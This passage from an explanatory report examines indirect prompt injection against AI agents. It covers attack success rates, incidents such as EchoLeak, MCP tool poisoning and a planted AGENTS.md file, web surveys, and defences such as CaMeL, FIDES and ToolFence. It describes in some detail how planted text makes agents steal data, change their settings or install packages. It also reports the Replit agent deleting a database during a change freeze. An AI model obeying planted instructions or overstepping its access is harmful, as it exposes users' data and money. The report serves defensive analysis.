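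OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. This may work better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training, and then only against the kind of attack used. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

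The company wrote in the same post, from 22 December 2025, that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it expects to work on the problem for years. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, on its plan to stay ahead of attackers through automated testing and rapid response.

OpenAI's statement is compatible with Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, though The Decoder contrasts the two. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what real attackers do, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.8% (95% confidence interval). OpenAI was writing about whether anyone can solve the problem for good, and a low measured rate doesn't settle that. It does show that a developer can make successful attacks much rarer without solving the problem.

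### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need about 350 attempts for a 50% chance.

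Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's published figures make it possible to check how far the formula is off.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
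| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is largest for long series of attempts. This is probably because p is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 43% of all scenarios, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. An email that has failed once is also likely to fail again if the attacker sends it unchanged.

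Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so the formula would predict no successes however often the attacker repeated it. The search, which used its failures to improve later attempts, succeeded in 75% of cases. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the two effects may have roughly cancelled out, since the number of successes against each model rose more or less in line with the number of attempts.

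After an attack succeeds once, the original value of p is a poor guide to whether it will work again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who needed a thousand attempts to find one email that worked can therefore expect far better odds with the next firm, if its agent is in a similar situation.

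In the formula, n is the number of attacks, so harmless emails don't count toward it. To turn a success rate into an expected number of incidents, a developer also needs to know how often attackers try, which none of these tests measures.

### Whether the tests favour the attacker

Few real attackers have the advantages these tests give. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could read the whole conversation before writing their attacks, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Nasr and colleagues' search had access to the detectors' confidence scores. An attacker who emails the bookkeeper doesn't know what she has asked her agent to do or which tools it has, and if the email fails, he may never find out why. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this and call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message.

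The success rates are averages over all participants' attempts, including beginners'. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so the averages probably understate how often an expert would succeed against any given model.

Knowing about the defence also seems to help an attacker less than one might expect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without being designed around it, and in 95% when it was given details of the defence.

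Feedback probably matters more. The replayed attacks give some idea of how an attacker would do without it, because nobody adjusted them to the new target. They worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Taking away feedback therefore makes the most robust model very hard to attack, but it makes surprisingly little difference for the weaker ones. Even these figures overstate how well such an attacker would do, because each attack was replayed in the scenario it was written for.

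An attacker can get some of that feedback by testing his attacks privately on an imitation of the bookkeeper's agent. He would have to guess her instructions, but an instruction to pay the month's invoices is easy to guess.

Developers should therefore base their estimate of an attacker's effort on what the agent can reach. Few attackers would spend a week on an agent that can only summarise newsletters, so a test with a fixed set of attacks may be a fair guide to its risk. An agent with a payment tool is worth a week of an attacker's time, so its developer should plan around the success rates of adaptive attackers.

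## What has happened in deployed systems

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone is attacking the agents people use, which tests alone cannot show. The weakest is researchers' demonstrations of attacks on released products, usually with their own accounts and data. Stronger evidence comes from investigators who find text that someone planted in a real attempt to attack agents. The strongest is confirmation from a victim or vendor that an attack did harm.

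Published lists of incidents often mix staged attacks with real ones. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, includes an attack that a security company staged on its own demonstration account. Zealynx's *WhatsApp MCP tool poisoning attack*, an entry in a security firm's library of hacks, labels another staged attack a "Confirmed" incident. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, a series that covers both breaches and research, argues that it matters why an attack works and what stops it, not whether attackers have used it yet. This is reasonable for an engineer fixing a flaw, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often agents are attacked.

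### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a user's data from it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The user asks Copilot for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent emails or news of a project. Copilot can read all the mail and files that the user can, and one of the emails it finds is from the attacker. The email looks like a routine business request to its recipient, but its instructions lead Copilot to collect confidential details and leave the email out of its answer.

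Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers got the data out through its answer. They had Copilot include an image whose web address contained the confidential details. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The user didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for images. The attack got past all three, evading the list by going through a Microsoft Teams service that was on it. Displaying the answer sent data out, which made it a consequential action even though the assistant only read and answered.

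Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes: Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and customers can reportedly stop it from using outside communications in some contexts. Both changes restrict what gets in or out, but they don't make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction that reaches it.

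Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their paper's subtitle. The attack was a demonstration against a real product, and the paper's timeline reports no sign that anyone used it in the wild. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*, Microsoft said that attackers had not reached sensitive user data. Microsoft runs both Copilot and Teams, so it was in a good position to check, but outsiders have only its statement to rely on.

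The basic method was not new either. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". In those earlier attacks, the data leaves when the user clicks a link.

### Tool servers

In 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrated several ways to exploit the outside text that reaches agents through the Model Context Protocol. In an early example that Willison describes, a tool adds two numbers, but its description also contains instructions for the model to read a private file and pass on the contents along with the numbers, so a user who asks for a sum gives away the file.

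Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two attacks on agents connected to WhatsApp. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code.

| | WhatsApp, through a tool description | WhatsApp, through a message | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked | To send a WhatsApp message | To send a WhatsApp message | To look at the open issues (public bug reports) in a public project |
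| Untrusted input | The description of an unrelated tool on the attacker's server | A WhatsApp message from the attacker | An issue that the attacker had filed |
| What the agent could reach | The user's WhatsApp chats, and a tool to send messages | The same | The user's GitHub account, including private projects |
| Result | The chat history went to the attacker's number | The user's contacts went to the attacker's number | Private details appeared in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code) |
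| What the vendor changed | Nothing that Invariant Labs mentions | Nothing that Invariant Labs mentions | Nothing on record |

The first WhatsApp attack worked solely through the description of the attacker's tool, which the agent never called. The tool supposedly supplied a fact of the day, and its description was harmless when the user approved it. The attacker's server replaced that description with a hostile one the second time it started, and the agent's software did not notify the user.

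Attacking through a message was somewhat harder. The wording that had worked in the tool description failed until the researchers made the message imitate the end of a WhatsApp record. Choi and colleagues later tested similar forged tool data. Invariant Labs suggests training may have taught models to give tool outputs less weight than tool descriptions.

Another security firm soon found the same weakness in tool descriptions. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you".

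The GitHub attack did not need a hostile tool. An agent running Claude Opus 4, then a very recent model, published the names of private projects along with the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The account and its contents were set up for a demonstration. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in GitHub's tool server. The agent could read the private projects because it was working through the user's own account.

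This makes it unclear who should fix the problem. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot do it alone, because the server correctly carried out the agent's request. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page by akhilesharora from a small security project, reports finding no response from GitHub, and that a request to look into the attack in August 2025 went stale without an official reply. This is weak evidence that GitHub did nothing, since a company can change a product without announcing it.

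MCP had a large revision in July 2026. In the opinion piece *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who develops such systems, argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who use it. If so, protection will vary between products.

By default, the agents in the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks asked the user to approve each tool call, but this gave little protection. In the first WhatsApp attack, the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, and the user would have had to scroll far to the right to see the stolen chats. Many users also turn off the approval prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by the security company Ox Security. A hostile server requested a harmless file, the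 user chose "always allow", and the server then got the kind of file that holds passwords without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour and that the model's own detection of malicious content was not a security boundary. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, but that matters little here because the harness controls when the user is prompted.

Similar attacks still worked on products in 2026. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* describes Friendly Fire, a demonstration by the AI Now Institute. A user asks Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex to check a software library for security problems. The library's documentation contains planted instructions, presented as part of a routine security tool, and the agent follows them and runs a malicious program without asking the user. The same text worked unchanged on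 Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all running in modes that let the agent approve its own commands. The attack, which was written for a particular job, worked on Opus 4.8 despite that model's good score on Gray Swan's benchmark.

### Planted text on the web

Researchers have searched the public web for planted text, with broadly reassuring results. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify each match as suspicious or not, then reviewed the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were harmless writing about prompt injection.

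The remaining text included pranks, such as an invisible request for AI assistants to change their tone, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, including one who lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of texts were written to steal data, and others to make an agent delete the user's files. Google thought even these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Its researchers did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

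Google reports that malicious text increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but does not give the number of cases, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The increase may reflect more site owners trying out something they had read about.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. An agent that read a hundred random pages a day would come across such a page about once every three and a half years.

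The site's own operator wrote 80.6% of these, often to protect content or to identify AI crawlers. People who supply content such as job advertisements to a platform wrote 17.6%. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from ordinary users' comments and posts. The most common text was a request for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages that contained such text. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the models could still see the page's structure, they complied in 0.2 to 1.1% of trials.

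Both searches matched known phrases, so they would miss the most dangerous texts, such as the EchoLeak email, which was written to avoid those phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including the bookkeeper's mailbox. The figure of eight pages in a million is therefore a minimum for the public web and does not cover email.

### Counts from security companies

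Security companies can see some of what the web searches miss because their products run on customers' systems, but they also sell protection against the attacks they count.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* says that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because text planted in documents and other content tends to be longer than what attackers type. Its *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* presents this finding under the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

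The 1% is also hard to interpret without the detector's error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred would report 1% even if there were no attacks. False alarms alone would not explain a fivefold rise, but new customers, a change to the detector or more agents reading long documents might.

The 2026 figures overstate the share of attacks among ordinary prompts if they include prompts from a game made for attacking agents. Rojas-Carulla's *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* describes an earlier analysis by his team at Check Point that did include such prompts. Its data, from late 2025, came from customers' systems and from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a public game in which people practise attacking agents. Attacks in the game have no victims, though they do show what people can think of.

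Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including tool servers and skill files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security's November report found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the tool servers and 26% of the skills it had flagged as suspicious. It also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. Without the number of flagged components, readers cannot estimate how likely a randomly chosen tool server is to be hostile.

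Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a public collection, and its human reviewers confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, were malicious. The scan had raised critical security issues in 534, so the total depends heavily on whether one counts warnings or confirmed cases. The count also does not show how many people installed the malicious skills, which do no harm until they are installed.

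### An attempt on a real user's computer

In one attempt in October 2026, an agent began to act on planted text. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos* reports that Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent just as it was trying to install a malicious package. The instruction came from a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

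Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or the user's permission. Operating systems warn users before they run a downloaded program, but give no warning about an AGENTS.md file because it is only text.

The file, written for Codex, was long and dull, like ordinary engineering guidelines. The researchers found that this helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. They mostly used a harmless substitute for the package. They then wrote a different file for Claude Code. Claude Code was harder to fool, but it sent them the user's login token about half the time.

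This file was an AGENTS.md in a downloads folder, so OpenAI's advice to trust a project's AGENTS.md over a stray file in such a folder does not help. Codex follows AGENTS.md files only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. According to Clubic, half of Forever Security's customers at least sometimes start an agent in their Downloads folder, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

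This is the best evidence here that someone has used a planted instruction against a real user's agent, and that the agent began to obey it. But it is a single case, reported by the company whose software stopped the attack.

### Confirmed losses

None of these cases is a confirmed loss from indirect prompt injection. Researchers ran the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks on their own setups, Microsoft says EchoLeak exposed no customer's data to attackers, and Forever Security says it stopped the installation. Other attacks may have had victims, and some of those victims may have gone public.

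Some lists of incidents suggest a worse record. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a paper in which Noma Security, a vendor, links risky combinations of permissions to what the article calls real incidents. One is ForcedLeak, in which text planted through a form on a company's website reached a sales agent built on Salesforce's software. Another is DockerDash, in which the planted text was in a software package's description. The article explains how both attacks work but names no victim of either.

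The same article reports one definite loss. During a freeze on changes, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives. No attacker was involved, so this is evidence about giving agents too much access, not about planted text. The article also describes the hijacking of Amazon's coding assistant Q, in which a malicious change told the assistant to wipe users' files. That instruction alone does not establish that anyone lost files. The article lists this among the cases that need no attacker, although someone had to submit the change.

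### The missing denominator

Even a full list of victims would not tell the bookkeeper how much danger she is in. Ten thefts would be alarming in ten thousand agent sessions and negligible in ten billion. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly

E = N × a × p

where N is the number of sessions, a is the share of sessions in which the agent reads an attacker's text, and p is the chance that the attack then works. The tests with adaptive attackers give estimates of p for particular models and tasks. The web searches give a rough idea of a for an agent that reads random public pages, which few agents do. None of these sources gives N, or the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

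Forever Security's 1,300 starts are a small part of such a denominator, but Forever Security would also need to publish how many of those sessions involved a planted file and how they ended. The companies that run the most popular agents are better placed to supply the figures. They would have to count both failed and successful attacks, and would have difficulty recognising all the successful ones.

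Selective reporting also skews the evidence in two ways, and nothing suggests that they cancel out. Researchers write up the attacks that work, and failed attempts rarely make the news, which makes agents look more vulnerable than they are. Companies have little reason to announce a theft that only they know about, which makes attacks look rarer than they are.

### Whether attacks are rare or go unseen

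An August 2026 article in SC Media describes the threat as "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are demonstrations. It adds that no widely understood catastrophe at the scale of a large company had yet happened. Google's findings fit this view. Google says the attacks were unsophisticated because they used to be difficult and the agents they reached often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Criminals who can already fool people with ordinary phishing emails have had little reason to learn a new method.

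Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. The SC Media article, whose author works with the security company Sophos, advises firms to assume that attackers will get control of the model and to limit the damage in advance.

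The opposing view is that successful attacks are already happening and nobody notices. The demonstrations show how attacks could go unnoticed. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email, and the WhatsApp attack hid the stolen chats outside the approval window. According to Noma Security, a firm's logs can show that an agent loaded a skill file and later sent an email, but connecting the email to a particular sentence in the file is largely guesswork.

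The argument that losses go unnoticed can explain away any lack of evidence, so it needs limits. It is most convincing for stolen data, because the owner still has the original and may never learn that it was copied. It is much less convincing for deleted files or large missing payments, which people notice. The absence of a known catastrophe by August 2026 is therefore some evidence that very large losses of this kind were rare. Small thefts could be much more common without anyone knowing.

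A victim who notices a loss may still misidentify the cause. If the bookkeeper's agent pays the attacker instead of the courier, the courier will eventually ask for its money, and the firm will find that the payment went to a new account number given in an email. The firm would probably report this as ordinary invoice fraud, so it would not be counted as an attack on an agent.

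## Designs that keep tool outputs from choosing actions

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to make a model harder to fool. Other designs assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and put ordinary software between it and its tools to limit what it can then do. For example, a program that compares an account number with a stored list returns the same result however persuasive an email is.

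### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

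1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model handles only the names. Willison lets the controller pass it an actual answer only when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that it does. A planted instruction in the email can spoil the summary but cannot make the assistant call a tool.

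Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software complicated, and a single mistake that lets an email's text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to trick the user into copying private data to the attacker's website.

### CaMeL

In a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another flaw in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but it relies on the quarantined model to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return his own address. The assistant then makes the call the user wanted, but with the attacker's address as an argument, and sends him the document.

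The paper's remedy, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, software that runs a program step by step (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
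2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. An address extracted from the notes keeps the notes' tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy.

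*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the policies as Python functions that receive the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending mail might require a recipient the user already trusts. The attacker's address would fail that check, and the system could then ask the user. CaMeL's tags record where a value came from but do not authorise anything by themselves, so they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, despite the name.

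The design also helps with privacy. The privileged model never receives the tool outputs, so the company running it doesn't either. A smaller model on the user's own computer could extract the data from them.

### The invoices in CaMeL

For the bookkeeper's request, the privileged model might write this program:

```
emails = read_mail(senders="suppliers", period="this month")
for email in emails:
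    invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
        "Find the amount, the account number and whether payment is due",
        email, output_schema=Invoice)
    if invoice.due:
        send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The program is complete before the agent opens an email. The printing company's email still reaches the quarantined model, which may well try to follow the hidden line about the supply contract. But that model has no tools and can return only an amount, an account number and a yes or no. The program also contains no call that opens a file or sends mail.

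The courier's email is more dangerous. The quarantined model correctly returns the attacker's account number, because that is the number in the email. Unless a policy checks the payee, the program pays the attacker. A hidden line telling the quarantined model to report the attacker's number as the printing company's could do the same damage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of these designs, likewise concludes that in dual-model agents generally, injected text "can add no call" but can make an answer wrong, and that the plan then uses that answer.

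The result therefore depends on the payment policy. The table assumes that all three suppliers' real accounts are on a list the firm keeps.

| Policy on the account number | Cleaning company | Printing company | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent pays | Agent pays | Agent pays the attacker |
| Must come from a trusted source | Agent stops | Agent stops | Agent stops |
| Must be on the firm's list | Agent pays | Agent pays | Agent stops |

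The second policy stops every payment because the bookkeeper relied on the emails for the account numbers. Choi and colleagues saw a similar problem with the strict version of CaMeL. The third policy works because it compares the account number with data the attacker cannot edit. It does not check the amount, so a forged email could still make the firm overpay a genuine supplier, though an attacker would seldom gain from that.

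The program also gives each email to the quarantined model separately. If it had put all three into one request, the hidden line in the printing company's email could have changed the account number reported for the courier.

### Labels and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s in which every piece of data has a security label and anything computed from it inherits that label. If a value z comes from x and y, its label is

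ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of the two labels, or combines them if neither covers the other. With the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", z is untrusted if either input is, which is the same idea as Biba's low-water mark. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read x, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read y, then only Ben and Carol may read z.

The rule would also have the low-water mark's drawback if it were applied to a whole context window, since a single email would make everything after it untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that avoids this by hiding data from the model. When part of a tool output has a more restrictive label than the context, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's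 name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it makes the whole context untrusted for the rest of the task.

The software then applies two main policies before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may go ahead only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. The policy can also require trusted arguments.
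- **Permitted flow:** data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second policy doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits where the data can go.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack that names the available tools. By their manual count, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies enforced. Without the policies, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the model could inspect a variable and then continue as usual. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

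| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, policies | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four environments, task completion falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, for two reasons. In the travel environment, only a tenth of the tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads, so most of the failures come from GPT-4o getting confused by the variables. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised completion there from 41% to 68%. In the banking environment, FIDES's completion rate is already close to 56%, the share of tasks that do not depend on what the agent reads, so a better model would gain little. Costa and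 colleagues report that many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to block.

The absence of successful attacks is little evidence that the courier's account number is safe, because Costa and colleagues say the policies in this test do not check tool arguments. A firm could make FIDES require a trusted account number, but the agent would then stop at all three invoices, as in the second row of the earlier table.

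### What the proofs cover

A proof about the software holds for every wording of an attack, while tests of a model can't rule out that some untested wording will succeed. But the proofs for these designs cover only particular properties and depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft paper, lists the main assumptions behind FIDES and CaMeL. The user, the planning model and the tools must be trustworthy, and only the data that the tools fetch may be hostile. The data labels and the policies must also be correct. If all this holds, untrusted data cannot influence any action that the policies protect. The guarantee does not cover the WhatsApp attack through a tool description, text that the user has pasted into the request, or ordinary mistakes by the model, such as misreading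 what the user wanted.

For secrets, Costa and colleagues show that FIDES's method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect of any series of steps the agent might take. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ agree on public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on public data.

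The agent therefore cannot copy a secret into public data, but the property does not cover the agent's choice of steps. If the agent emails Ann when a secret is "yes" and Ben when it is "no", anyone who sees the email learns the secret, even though the email doesn't contain it. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because ruling out such hints would require forbidding almost any public action after the agent reads something private. They also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and they don't consider clues such as timing.

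*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby and colleagues, has a stronger theorem. In its model of an agent, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that the system treats as trusted, even by changing which steps the agent takes. CaMeL's actual interpreter does not fully provide this guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, discusses two faults that Garby and colleagues found. One is in how CaMeL handles branches the program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined the result. The other fault is in how CaMeL retries after a failure. Some failures depend on private data, so a series of retries can reveal part of it.

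Even without these faults, an attacker can influence which of the program's branches runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this "branch steering" and permits it. In the bookkeeper's program, whoever writes an email influences whether the agent treats payment as due. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case where this leaks private data. The plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, and injected text makes that answer 1 exactly when the value in some private notes is 1. Which branch runs then reveals that value, even though every tag on the data is correct.

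### Narrower tasks and shorter outputs

Developers can get some of this protection without an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to isolate untrusted data from an agent's choice of actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and returns an answer short enough for software to check. In the paper's example, each model returns only whether its file contains an invoice, and an agent with tools then works from those answers. A hostile file can cause a wrong answer about itself but cannot affect the answers about other files.

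The patterns work by constraining agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (paper quoted in Willison, 2025). This may be no loss for a firm that only wants to sort its mail.

Another approach is to cut each tool output down to what the agent needs. An agent sending an email needs an address, but a contacts tool may also return a description and comments, where an attacker can hide instructions. In Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, a model first specifies the data a call should return, its format, and any limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the matching data from the output, so a field restricted to an email address or a date has no room for a paragraph of instructions.

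This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email it has to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore show the text to a model first and check whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, they have the model remove the part responsible. With both steps, fewer than 1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on average, and the agent completed a moderate share of its tasks. Between 0.2 and 1 attacks succeeded for every hundred tasks completed, compared with 3 to 6 for Tool Filter, the next best defence.

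Those attacks were fixed, however. The parsing model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker who adapts could target it. The courier's email could get through without targeting the parser, because a false account number has the format the agent expects.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model as the guard, but doesn't show it the raw tool output. The guard receives the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps, and checks whether they are consistent. AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% on fixed attacks and lowered task completion by 1.45%. If the guard rejects a call, the agent gets an explanation and one more try, and the second call runs unchecked.

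### Authorising each argument

A list of permitted tools cannot protect an agent whose task is to make payments, because the attacker wants it to use the same tool as the bookkeeper does. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, therefore authorise the arguments of a call as well as the tool. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. If the user asks for one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission is roughly

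(send_money, recipient = BillPay, amount = 100, uses = 1)

Each sensitive argument must either equal a value in the user's request (or in a trusted record) or appear in the output of a particular tool, such as the bill the user named. Ordinary software checks that every proposed call fits these permissions, comes at the right stage of the task, and does not exceed the allowed number of uses. A second payment to BillPay would fail because only one is allowed, and a payment to anyone else would fail whatever the tool outputs contained.

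If the first set of permissions leaves out a step that the task turns out to need, a separate model reviews the agent's proposal and can add a permission for this task only.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with other defences on several benchmarks, including AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They also used MCPTox, which plants text in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many steps. The table gives their results for Qwen3-Max.

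| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack, AgentDojo | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
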